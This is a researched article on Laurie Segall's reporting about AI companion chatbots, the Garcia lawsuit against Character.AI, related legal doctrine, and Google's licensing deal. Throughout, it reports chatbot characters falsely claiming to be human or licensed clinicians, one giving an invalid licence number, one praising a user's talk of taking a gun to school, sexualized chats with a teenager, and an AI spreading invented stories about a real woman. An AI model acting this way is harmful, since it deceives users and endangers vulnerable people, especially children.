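# Laurie Segall on the legal responsibility of AI companion makers and Google's Character.AI deal

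## Segall's case for holding the makers of AI companions responsible

Laurie Segall is an American technology journalist. She began covering start-ups for CNN in 2009 and became its senior technology correspondent. In 2017 she hosted *Mostly Human*, a documentary series that, according to her CNN staff profile, *Laurie Segall*, explored sex, love and death through the lens of technology. She left CNN in 2019 to co-found the studio now called Mostly Human Media, and since March 2026 she has hosted a weekly podcast, also called *Mostly Human*. Several episodes cover AI companions, chatbots built to act as a friend, partner, therapist or fictional character in a lasting relationship with the user.

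Since 2024, when she interviewed Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who was suing the company behind an AI companion chatbot, Segall has been interested in who should answer for the harm these chatbots do.

### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character Technologies makes the app Character.AI, which Segall described in CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* as "an AI fantasy platform" where people talk with favourite characters or create their own. A user creates a character by supplying a name, a picture and some general instructions, and can then open it to everyone else on the app. Every character, whether set up by a user or the company, gets its replies from the same large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce plausible next words. The company can read users' chats, but parents cannot see their children's,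 and the person who publishes a character cannot read what it tells other people.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after using the app for about ten months. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lead lawyers, said in Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024) that his chats began with factual questions and banter, then became long romantic role-play with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia, herself a lawyer, spent two months after his death investigating his digital life and recovered some of the conversations by resetting his password, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025). In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the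 company's technology and rehired the two men that August. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company in Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and Garcia told a Senate subcommittee much the same in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

Jain accepts that there may have been other factors in Setzer's life besides the chatbot, and that the character sometimes tried to dissuade him from suicide. But she complains that at other times it steered the conversation back to suicide, and that in the chats she has seen, the app never pointed him to help.

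Character.AI called the death tragic and disputed part of the record. Users can edit a character's replies, and Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that Setzer had done so "in a number of instances" and had written the most sexually graphic lines himself. Segall read the chats and has called the chatbot "highly sexualized", but if Ruoti is right, Setzer wrote some of what she read. Ruoti was referring only to the explicit wording, however, and doesn't dispute Setzer's attachment to the chatbot.

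### From one death to a type of product

Segall published the Garcia interview as *Grieving Mother: AI was the stranger in my home* on *Dear Tomorrow*, then a new show from Mostly Human Media. On 24 October 2024 the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative technology design, ran the whole interview on its own podcast, along with a conversation between Segall and Aza Raskin, one of the Center's founders. In the summary in *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), the Center connects Setzer's death to social media firms' race for people's attention, which it predicts generative AI will "supercharge" by targeting the need for intimacy. Segall has drawn the same parallel many times since.

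She recalled in Mostly Human's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026) that she and her team were asking at the time whether the death was "an outlier" or "the alarm bell". Later events have made it harder to see the death as an outlier. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025, three lawsuits had accused OpenAI and Character.AI of building products that harm minors. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued, alleging that in conversations from 2025, characters encouraged users to starve themselves and to self-harm. These claims are allegations, and a few lawsuits about an app with millions of users can't show how common harm is, but they do show that Garcia's complaint is not the only one.

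By the spring of 2026, Segall had broadened her focus from one app to a way of building products. On 7 May she released Mostly Human's *AI Wants to Be Your Friend. That's the Problem* (2026), a conversation with Tristan Harris, the former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center. In her introduction, she says that social media hacked our attention and that AI "is hacking our attachment". The episode contains the fullest account of her own views and of the tests she ran on Character.AI.

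### Her tests of the app

Segall and her team tested the app around the time of the Garcia interview. She told CBS News that October that a "psychologist" character had claimed to be a trained medical professional. When the team asked a character whether it was human, it replied that it was a human sitting behind a screen. In her 2026 account, Segall added that the psychologist kept insisting it was a real licensed therapist after the testers said they knew it wasn't real, while a small disclaimer on the same screen warned that characters make everything up. The team also looked for the crisis resources that AI companies usually show users who talk about self-harm, and found none. Character.AI said it had added them, but Segall replied that her team had not come across them "as of last week".

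The other test she describes used a "school bully" character, whose role is to bully the user. Segall wrote that she was thinking of bringing a gun to school. The character first told her not to, but about four messages later, by her account, it told her she was "really brave". She attributes this to such chatbots being designed to follow the user's lead, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Her observations are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, and others have reported it too. Jain reported therapist characters that claimed a PhD and a licence within minutes, and Carlton, the Center's policy director, pointed to app-store reviews from people who believed that a human was typing. The behaviour also continued after the publicity. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked Character.AI characters in November 2026 whether they were human, and an Oscar Wilde character replied, "I am quite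 human, I assure you". That reply can fairly be defended as fiction the user asked for, but the defence is much weaker for a psychologist character, whose user may take the answer as a credential and act on the advice that follows.

Segall's account doesn't establish how often chatbots respond this way. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same message can get a warning on one run and praise on the next, and Segall doesn't say how many times she tried. She also steered the conversation, and an adult who writes about a gun to see how a chatbot will respond is not a typical user. Her report of the bully's reply is a paraphrase from memory, given in an interview long afterwards. This kind of test also can't show injury, because nobody was hurt. Showing that a chatbot's reply led a child to harm requires evidence about that particular child.

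The same limits apply to tests that favour the company. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the conduct alleged in Kentucky's complaint and could not. Character.AI had added safety measures by then, so his result is some evidence of how the app behaved in October 2026 but very little evidence of how it behaved in 2025. To establish how often the conduct occurs, someone would have to run fixed prompts many hundreds of times or review the stored conversations, which the company holds.

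### The argument, step by step

Segall's remarks can be arranged into a four-step argument: AI companions are designed to create intimacy, that intimacy helps the companies grow, the danger was foreseeable, and so the designers should be held responsible for it. Some steps are stronger than others, and not all of them rest on her own words.

Segall's evidence about design is the sycophancy she met in her tests and the three dots that appear while a reply is on its way, which "make it seem a little more human". Harris adds characters that claim to have just got back from dinner. The dots are clearly a design choice, but the characters' claims to be human may not be. They could come from deliberate training, as Carlton alleges, or they could be a by-product of a model that has learned to stay in role. Jain was asked what data had produced the behaviour and replied, "We don't know." In her own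 testing, characters with explicit instructions to avoid anything sexual became sexual within minutes. That result weakens the claim that it is really users who create their characters. It also suggests that the company had little control over its model, which is a different fault from wanting the outcome.

Segall claims that companies chasing "more eyeballs" will keep whatever makes a chatbot feel human, because people come back for it. "We scroll for the dopamine hit with social media," she told the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, whereas with AI "we scroll for intimacy". The comparison is weak on revenue, because a social network earns advertising money from every extra minute, while Character.AI had paying customers and, as Jain notes, significant operating costs. A subscriber who chats all night may therefore cost the company more than she pays. Harris answers that the conversations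 are themselves valuable as training data for stronger models. If he is right, companies still have an incentive to keep people talking, but the talk could be of any kind, not only romantic.

Segall argues mostly from the history of social media that the harms of AI companions were foreseeable. She covered social media when the industry was young and remembers asking its enthusiasts "have you thought about this?" The harms came anyway, and she thinks a company that builds on the same incentives has been warned. Yet she also says of the danger to children in 2024 that "no one was talking about it", which a defence lawyer could quote to argue that the makers did not foresee it. Both remarks can be true if the people who knew were inside the industry, and the evidence for that comes from Garcia's side. Carlton says that both founders, while still at Google, put their names to a research paper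 on the harms that follow when people treat AI as human. Such a paper is far better evidence of what the makers knew than any analogy with Facebook.

Segall says least about the last step. When the conversation with Harris turns to law, she asks him what rules he would like to see, and he proposes that chatbots should not pose as humans or claim to hold a licence. The argument that the designer should pay comes from Jain and Carlton, who base it on product liability, the law that makes those who make or sell a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. They also expected Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, to matter less here, because the company's own model writes the replies. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports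 that Character Technologies has since filed for Chapter 11, the form of US bankruptcy in which a company keeps operating under court supervision.

Garcia's reason for holding the designer responsible rather than the parents is that parents "don't know what we don't know". Jain says Garcia had warned her son about predators online, but it had not crossed her mind that the app could be one. Segall also reported on a case involving another companion app, Sesame, in which neither parents nor users could have helped. In Mostly Human's *AI Was My Stalker*, she talks to a woman who had never used Sesame, accepted its terms or seen a disclaimer. Its AI told users invented stories about the woman until some of them tried to find her. The maker was better placed to prevent this than anyone else involved.

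### Loneliness, and the benefits she grants

The companies' best moral argument is that many people are lonely and an AI companion helps. Segall says Character.AI's chief executive made this argument, and she responds by asking, "isn't the cure for loneliness humans?" That is a strong reply to a company that offers chatbots in place of people, but it is little help to users who have no one to turn to, and those are the users the companies have in mind.

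Harris tries to support her case by citing Romanian orphans whose growth was stunted because they lacked human attention, and infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers. Both are cases of near-total deprivation in infancy. Setzer lived at home with his parents and two younger brothers, and the situation of an adult who talks to a chatbot after work is even less like those cases. The studies support the view that a chatbot can't replace a baby's caregiver, but they don't show whether it makes a lonely adult lonelier.

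Segall also sees benefits in AI companions and chatbots. At a pop-up AI dating café in New York she met Christopher, a married man who uses a companion app about once a week, with his wife's knowledge. He says it will save his marriage because he can unload a bad day on it and spare his wife. Segall said he gave her "a bit of hope" because he seemed to understand the app's limits, but she wondered whether he was typical. She tells Harris that many people can't afford a therapist and that AI could give them access to therapy and medical information. She expects "extraordinary upsides" from AI, and she talks to ChatGPT so much about business and a relative's illness that her husband calls it the third party in their marriage. Her case is against products that pass themselves off as people and gain from users' dependence, especially when the users are children, and not against chatbots that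 help or comfort people.

### The Center for Humane Technology's part in the story

A sceptic may note that Segall got her central source and much of her vocabulary from the Center for Humane Technology, which has a stake in the outcome. The Center introduced her to Garcia and broadcast the interview. Harris says his team served as expert advisers in Setzer's case and others, and Pete Furlong, a policy researcher there, "worked on the case against Character.AI", according to Fortune. The Center also campaigns for a federal liability law of its own design, and Harris said in November 2024 that he wanted "a big tobacco style moment" from the litigation.

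Segall has been open about how she met Garcia, telling Harris on air, "Your team at CHT introduced us to a woman named Megan." She has also said that she was about five months pregnant with a son when she interviewed Garcia, and that the story felt personal. Disclosing the introduction would have been more useful in October 2024, when the lawsuit was news, but the CBS News write-up of her appearance that month doesn't mention the Center. Still, advocates routinely put journalists in touch with victims, and Garcia's case did not originate with the Center. Garcia found Jain herself, by email, about two months after her son died. The episode list of Mostly Human shows that Segall's guests also include people who build these systems, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Neil Parikh, whose company makes an AI therapy app.

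The connection is a reason to be careful with Segall's claims about what the companies intended, because she relies on Harris for them and does not press him. For instance, he tells her that Google spun Character.AI out because the product was too risky for Google's own brand. She does not question this, although Google had told CBS News in 2024 that it had no part in developing the app. The connection is no reason to doubt what she saw on the screen, which other people have also seen.

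## Whether a companion chatbot is a product, a platform or a speaker

Garcia's lawyers treat Character.AI as a defective product. The company can invoke Section 230 by arguing that the app is a platform for characters its users write, or the First Amendment by arguing that the characters' replies are speech. A court could classify different parts of the app differently, treating a missing age check as a product defect and a character's joke as speech. Most of the dispute is about cases that are harder to classify than these.

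### What a plaintiff must prove about a product

To win a design defect claim, a plaintiff has to show that the thing is a product, that every copy has a danger that a reasonable, safer design would have avoided, and that the danger caused the injury. Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* notes that a maker can be strictly liable, however careful it was, or liable for negligence if the plaintiff proves it was careless.

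Failure to warn means selling a product without telling users of a danger that the maker knew or should have known about. The plaintiff has to show that a warning would have changed what happened. In Florida, where Garcia sued, she would lose if she had ignored a warning label or already knew the risk. She alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers, and that his therapist didn't know he was using it and blamed social media for his troubles. The app did tell users that characters make things up, but that warning doesn't cover dependence.

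Product liability claims face an obstacle because courts have usually not treated words and ideas as products. The Dispatch cites the video game Mortal Kombat and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which judges refused to call products when families blamed them for a killing and a suicide. Judges have been more willing to call an app a product when the alleged fault lay in how it worked. A Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product after a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver said the app had distracted the driver. In March 2026 it was still unclear whether strict liability extends to language models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

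### Whose words the characters produce

Section 230 protects a company if it provides an interactive computer service, the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from "another information content provider". Character.AI plainly meets the first condition, and a claim about what a character told a child arguably meets the second, so the argument is about the third. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same sentence, and a company that is one of them loses the protection.

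In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring makes the case for protecting generative AI, relying on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. Character.AI could add, as OpenAI can't, that its users name the characters, describe them and sometimes rewrite their replies. But *Taamneh* was decided under an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230, and Twitter's algorithm passed on posts that people had already written.

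Reason reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law does not cover chatbots. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reaches the same conclusion about false statements that originate with a chatbot. It borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel. The Institute for Security and Technology finds the question harder, since the user doesn't control the reply, the developer doesn't compose it and the model isn't a legal person. But under Section 230, a company that is even partly responsible for content loses protection for it, and it is hard to see how a company that trains and runs a model has no responsibility for what the model writes. Cox's view seems right for most replies, though not for text that a user typed in.

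Character Technologies doesn't appear to have sought dismissal under Section 230. Judge Anne Conway's 49-page order of 20 May 2025 addresses the defendants' arguments and never mentions the statute. A defendant can still raise the defence later, in its answer to the complaint, but no court ruled on a Section 230 defence in this case before the parties settled.

### The rights of speakers and listeners

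The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as legislation, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power against it. A company can invoke it by arguing that the people who built the chatbot are expressing something through it, or that users have a right to receive the replies, whoever or whatever produced them.

The second argument, based on listeners' rights, is more promising for a chatbot maker because it doesn't require a human author. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson rely partly on it to defend protection for AI output in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). The Supreme Court recognised such rights in 1965, when it upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The argument also lets a company defend a chatbot's words without admitting that it wrote them, an admission that would damage any Section 230 defence.

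Even protected speakers can be liable for some of what they say, including defamation and fraud, so a company that convinces a court its chatbot's output is speech can still lose the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to escape a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI.

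### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Segall's team met a "psychologist" character that insisted it was licensed, and Pennsylvania has since sued over a similar one. Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that an investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, the character offered to book an assessment. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

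If a patient brought a product liability claim over Emilie, the defect would be that the app lets a character claim a medical licence. A filter that blocks such claims would be a safer design and looks feasible. The patient would have trouble proving causation, because she would have to show that she relied on the claim and was worse off for it. Garcia had a similar problem. Her son used a character labelled a "licensed CBT therapist", but Conway noted that she never specifically alleged that he believed it was licensed. Pennsylvania avoids this problem by suing under its Medical Practice Act, which lets the state stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was injured.

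The platform defence depends on who wrote each statement. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, and the company can fairly say that the words "Doctor of psychiatry" are that user's. The licence number appeared only when the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, and the creator probably hadn't typed one in beforehand. The company should have the creator's instructions on file, which could settle whether the number came from the user.

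The company's best free-speech argument is that an actor may play a psychiatrist and that "You are her patient" invites role-play. A user who wants that scene has an interest in receiving it. But a user who asks whether the doctor is licensed in his state may want a true answer, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two users. States have long forbidden people to pose as doctors to patients, and a false claim to a credential is among the easiest kinds of speech to restrict.

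### What Conway decided

Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, which ask a court to end a lawsuit early. In deciding them, the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was aimed at Garcia's son and not at Garcia herself. She allowed the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices to proceed, including those against Google.

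Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of her young male customers. The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it mainly compared the output to video-game characters and social media. Conway found that it had not explained the resemblance. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas, and the defendants had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

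Conway then turned to a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 case. If a platform uses a language model to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them, has any human made an expressive choice? Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example than like a rule a person had written, and said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

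This is the weakest part of the order. Barrett was asking about the rights of a platform that removes posts, and she left her question open. More importantly, Conway had just accepted that the company could rely on its listeners' rights, but still looked for a human speaker. If listeners have their own rights, the absence of a human choice behind each sentence shouldn't be decisive.

She treated the product question more carefully, separating Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

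Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* takes the ruling to show that the judge saw "a substantial argument against Character.AI", but Garcia needed only a plausible claim, which is a lower standard. Nobody had yet tested her evidence or heard the company's. The decision doesn't bind other judges, and Conway could have changed her mind about speech with a fuller record. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately after losing a motion to dismiss. The case ended before an appeals court considered the speech question.

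### The free-speech critics

FIRE, a US free-speech group, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". The critics' case starts from precedent. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Character Technologies argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies for harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The reasoning is that a song or game reaches millions of people, its maker can't know which of them are at risk, and a maker liable for the worst reaction would release only what was safe for the most vulnerable person in the audience.

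That reasoning applies to chatbots with some force. A company facing damages for every conversation about suicide can easily protect itself by ending all of them. That would cut off adults who are writing a tragedy or who find it easier to describe a bad night to a machine. The developers' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry, according to the Free Speech Center. The effect on users is the better argument, since they did nothing wrong and are not in court to object.

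Age limits on companion chatbots also raise free-speech and privacy problems. Children have free-speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games. Age checks also affect every adult user, who may have to show identification before discussing something private.

Garcia answered that the company wanted to extend the First Amendment from human expression to a system that people can't fully examine, let alone control. In Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she compares the chatbot to a parrot that predicts responses without understanding them. The comparison is a decent reply to the claim that Character Technologies was speaking, but it barely answers the claim based on listeners' rights, because a reader can learn from a text even if its source didn't understand it.

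A better reply is that a chatbot, unlike a song, answers one person, who may have just written that he is in danger, and the company can read the exchange. Precedents about mass audiences fit that situation badly. In a 2019 case about private conversation, the highest court of Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. Carter knew what she was doing, though, and plaintiffs can't show the same of a language model, so they would have to show what its makers knew.

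### Can design be separated from talk?

The plaintiffs' main answer to the critics is that they are attacking the app's design, not its opinions. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* criticizes Conway's treatment of speech but accepts her distinction between design and opinions, which it says let her avoid the First Amendment. It also points out that she called the chatbot's output "expressions" when she made this distinction, a few pages after declining to call it speech.

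One way to test a claimed defect is to ask whether an engineer could fix it without deciding which words the app may produce. An engineer could add an age check, time limits or parental controls, or remove the typing dots that Segall noticed, without making that decision. Preventing flattery, sexual role-play with a child or claims to a false medical licence would require it. The human mannerisms on Conway's list are harder to classify because they include stuttering and noises such as "Uhm", which are part of the text.

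Conway connected the two by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That can't be enough by itself. Everything a chatbot writes depends on its design, so the same reasoning would turn any complaint about its words into a complaint about a product.

The claims most clearly about design also tend to be the least connected to the injury. Before August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let in Setzer, who was 14. To help him, the company would have needed to give teenagers a different chatbot, one that differed largely in what it said. Plaintiffs can therefore use the design argument to get past a motion to dismiss, but at trial they will probably have to defend some limits on content, such as sexual talk with children.

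Social media companies are also contesting the line between a platform and the speech it carries. Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out an addiction verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was hooked on other people's posts and not on the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A chatbot maker would have a harder time with that argument because its own model writes most of what keeps users there.

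### The law since May 2025

Later rulings have mostly gone against Section 230 as a shield for AI output, though none concerned a companion app. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) recounts a March 2026 ruling that Section 230 did not protect Meta's alleged use of AI to generate text and images for scam advertisements. The plaintiffs lost on other grounds. Techdirt reports that a Munich court, applying German law, held Google directly responsible for its AI search summaries as its own content. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt that the law's main purpose was to get bad cases thrown out early.

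A California federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok in August 2026 that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The decision is of limited help to someone suing a chatbot maker, because a chatbot produces sentences rather than choosing among posts. A suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University may test the question more directly. The widow who is suing contends, in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

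Plaintiffs have also applied the product theory to ChatGPT. A California court coordinated twelve such cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Garcia's co-counsel Meetali Jain pleaded design defect and failure to warn in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that by 25 October no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. He also counted at least seven states suing OpenAI under consumer-protection law, where the state doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT is a product. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's suit to be a model for other plaintiffs and a guide for lawmakers.

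Congress could settle by statute whether a companion chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Plaintiffs would no longer have to argue that software is a product rather than a service. Like any ordinary statute, the act could not remove a First Amendment defence. Fortune reported that an earlier Hawley bill, which would have denied AI companies Section 230 protection, failed when Senator Ted Cruz objected.

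States have moved faster by regulating companions directly. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer in the company's bankruptcy could lift those restrictions (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

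Another California law, AB 489, bars AI systems from implying that they hold a health-care licence. It would apply to a character like Emilie in California whether or not a chatbot is a product. Because the law openly restricts what a chatbot can say, a company could challenge it under the First Amendment, but the company would have to defend a false medical credential.

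## Whether Google answers for Character.AI

In her 2026 conversation with Harris on Mostly Human, Segall asks why chatbots are so hard to put down, and Harris brings up Google. He says that Google was "kind of the parent company" of Character.AI, which "was spun out of Google" because fictional characters talking to children were too risky for Google's brand, and that the children's conversations would supply training data for a stronger Google model. Segall makes no claim of her own about Google's liability.

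Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain had been more careful in her 2024 interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She said Google either "implicitly endorsed" the founders' plan or, at a minimum, knew the risks and supplied the computing anyway. Carlton said on the same programme that the founders left because Google was unwilling to launch their product. Such a disagreement is hard to reconcile with the idea of a parent company moving a risky product out of sight.

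### From LaMDA to the licence

Much of the public record comes from Garcia's complaint. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised it in the court's *Order* (2025) and had to assume it was true. Noam Shazeer led the Google team that built LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, according to MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal*. In 2021 he and Daniel De Freitas asked Google to release it publicly. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. Garcia alleged that they began work on their start-up while still at Google. They left in November 2021 (MediaPost says Shazeer left in October), and Character.AI appeared on the web almost a year later.

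In May 2023 the start-up signed a partnership with Google Cloud. Google supplied the specialised processors that language models run on, and received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Jain valued the support at tens of millions of dollars or more. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying on 404 Media's account of a court declaration, puts the start-up's computing costs at $13.8 million a month in 2024. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

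On 2 August 2024, Character Technologies announced the licensing deal, for a reported $2.7 billion. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model, gave up its convertible note and rehired both founders. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that about 30 of their colleagues went with them. Fortune (2026) reports that Shazeer now co-leads work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and that De Freitas is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

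Setzer died five months before the deal, so nothing Google did under the licence could have contributed to his death. The deal may be evidence of how close the two companies already were and could matter more to people harmed later. But Garcia's case against Google depends on what Google knew and did up to February 2024.

### A licence in place of a purchase

A non-exclusive licence lets Google use the model while its owner stays free to use it and license it to others. The defendants told Conway that only Google had taken a licence. Character Technologies kept the app and its users. Its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. The company said it would focus on adapting models that others had trained, with Google's licence money helping to pay for the work.

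Microsoft had recently struck a similar deal with the start-up Inflection, and Amazon with Adept. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls such deals "hackquisitions" and says Google's was by far the largest at the time. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, puts "acquiring" in quotation marks when describing what Google did.

The form of the deal affects antitrust review. Under US merger law, companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. Companies generally don't have to give notice of a non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers, because nobody has bought the company. Officials can still investigate afterwards, but by then the engineers have changed employers, and a court can't easily order them back.

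The form of a deal also affects who is liable in lawsuits. When two companies merge, the surviving one takes on the other's liabilities. When a buyer purchases a company's shares, that company keeps its liabilities, and the buyer owns a company that may have to pay them. A buyer of assets usually avoids the seller's liabilities, unless a court decides that the sale was effectively a merger or that the buyer is a continuation of the old business. Google bought neither the company nor its app, so Character Technologies kept its own liabilities. Anyone who wants Google to pay has to show that Google itself did something wrong.

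A lawyer could argue that the deal was more than a licence, since the founders, key researchers and the right to use the model all went to Google, and Garcia alleged that it left behind "a shell of a company". That argument would probably fail, because Character Technologies went on running the app for more than two years, adding advertising and in-app purchases, before it filed for bankruptcy. Courts also usually look for the old company's owners becoming owners of the new one, and a licence doesn't give them a stake in it.

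The deal's structure doesn't reveal Google's motive either. A company that wanted to avoid regulators and lawsuits might well choose a licence, but so might one that wanted Shazeer back and had no use for a role-play app.

### The "spun out" claim

In a corporate spin-off, a parent company puts part of its business into a new company and then keeps the shares or hands them to its own shareholders. Nothing on the public record shows that Google did this with Character.AI. The founders resigned after Google turned them down, then raised money from outside investors. Google's convertible note came about eighteen months after they left. Google says it doesn't own the start-up or hold a stake in it, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Harris uses the word loosely, as does a post on Eric Goldman's blog that refers to changes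 made "post-spinout". "Parent company" is more misleading, because a listener would take it to mean that Google owned the business.

Harris's claim about risk has more support, since Google did refuse to release the founders' chatbot. But Google cited safety and fairness, and the emphasis on its brand comes from Carlton and from Garcia's complaint. The complaint goes further than either Carlton or Jain by alleging that the founders set up the company to bypass Google's safety protocols and protect its brand before returning. Google tried to persuade them to stay, which would be odd if it was part of such a plan.

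Harris gave a better version of the argument in 2024, when he said that large technology companies let start-ups enter markets that are too risky for the large companies themselves, then buy the winners once the "reckless period" is over. This doesn't require any agreement at the outset, only that the founders expect somebody to pay at the end. The argument fits the known facts and is a serious complaint about how the industry works, but profiting from another company's recklessness is not by itself a legal wrong.

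There is weaker evidence for his claim about training data. Carlton says that Character.AI's terms of service let the company retrain its model on whatever users typed. Google later licensed that model, which users' conversations had helped to shape. Garcia alleged that Google also had access to user data itself, including her son's. Conway allowed the allegation to stand but noted that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, might show it to be untrue. The parties settled without any public finding. Google's servers may have stored the chats, but storing a customer's data doesn't give a cloud company the right to train on it. There is no public evidence that Google used either the chats or the licensed model to improve Gemini.

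### The claim that Google supplied a part

Garcia's lawyers argued that Google was a component-part manufacturer, a firm that supplies part of someone else's product. Florida law makes such a firm liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into the product and thereby made the product defective. The part was the language model, which Garcia alleged "was invented and initially built at Google".

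Conway said that the claim that Google was a component supplier would fail if it rested only on Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. In an earlier case, a court had refused to treat drug companies as component suppliers merely because a generic manufacturer copied their labels. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. On Google's participation, Conway cited the cloud partnership and the allegation that without Google's processors Character.AI "wouldn't be a product".

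This last step is weak. A processor runs whatever model the customer loads onto it, so renting one out is very different from building a Google model into an app. By the complaint's dates, Character.AI had also been on the web for months before the May 2023 partnership. Conway herself cited a case in which the court found that a firm's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn was not substantial participation. A seat designer seems more involved in the finished car than a cloud company is in a customer's chatbot.

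The theory would be much stronger if Google's own code or a trained Google model had ended up in the app. Garcia alleged this "on information and belief", meaning she believed it but couldn't yet prove it. Jain said in 2024 that the founders had boasted of building their model from scratch, and that her team was "led to believe" much of the preparatory work had happened at Google. Even if it had, the engineers may have left with know-how rather than a component.

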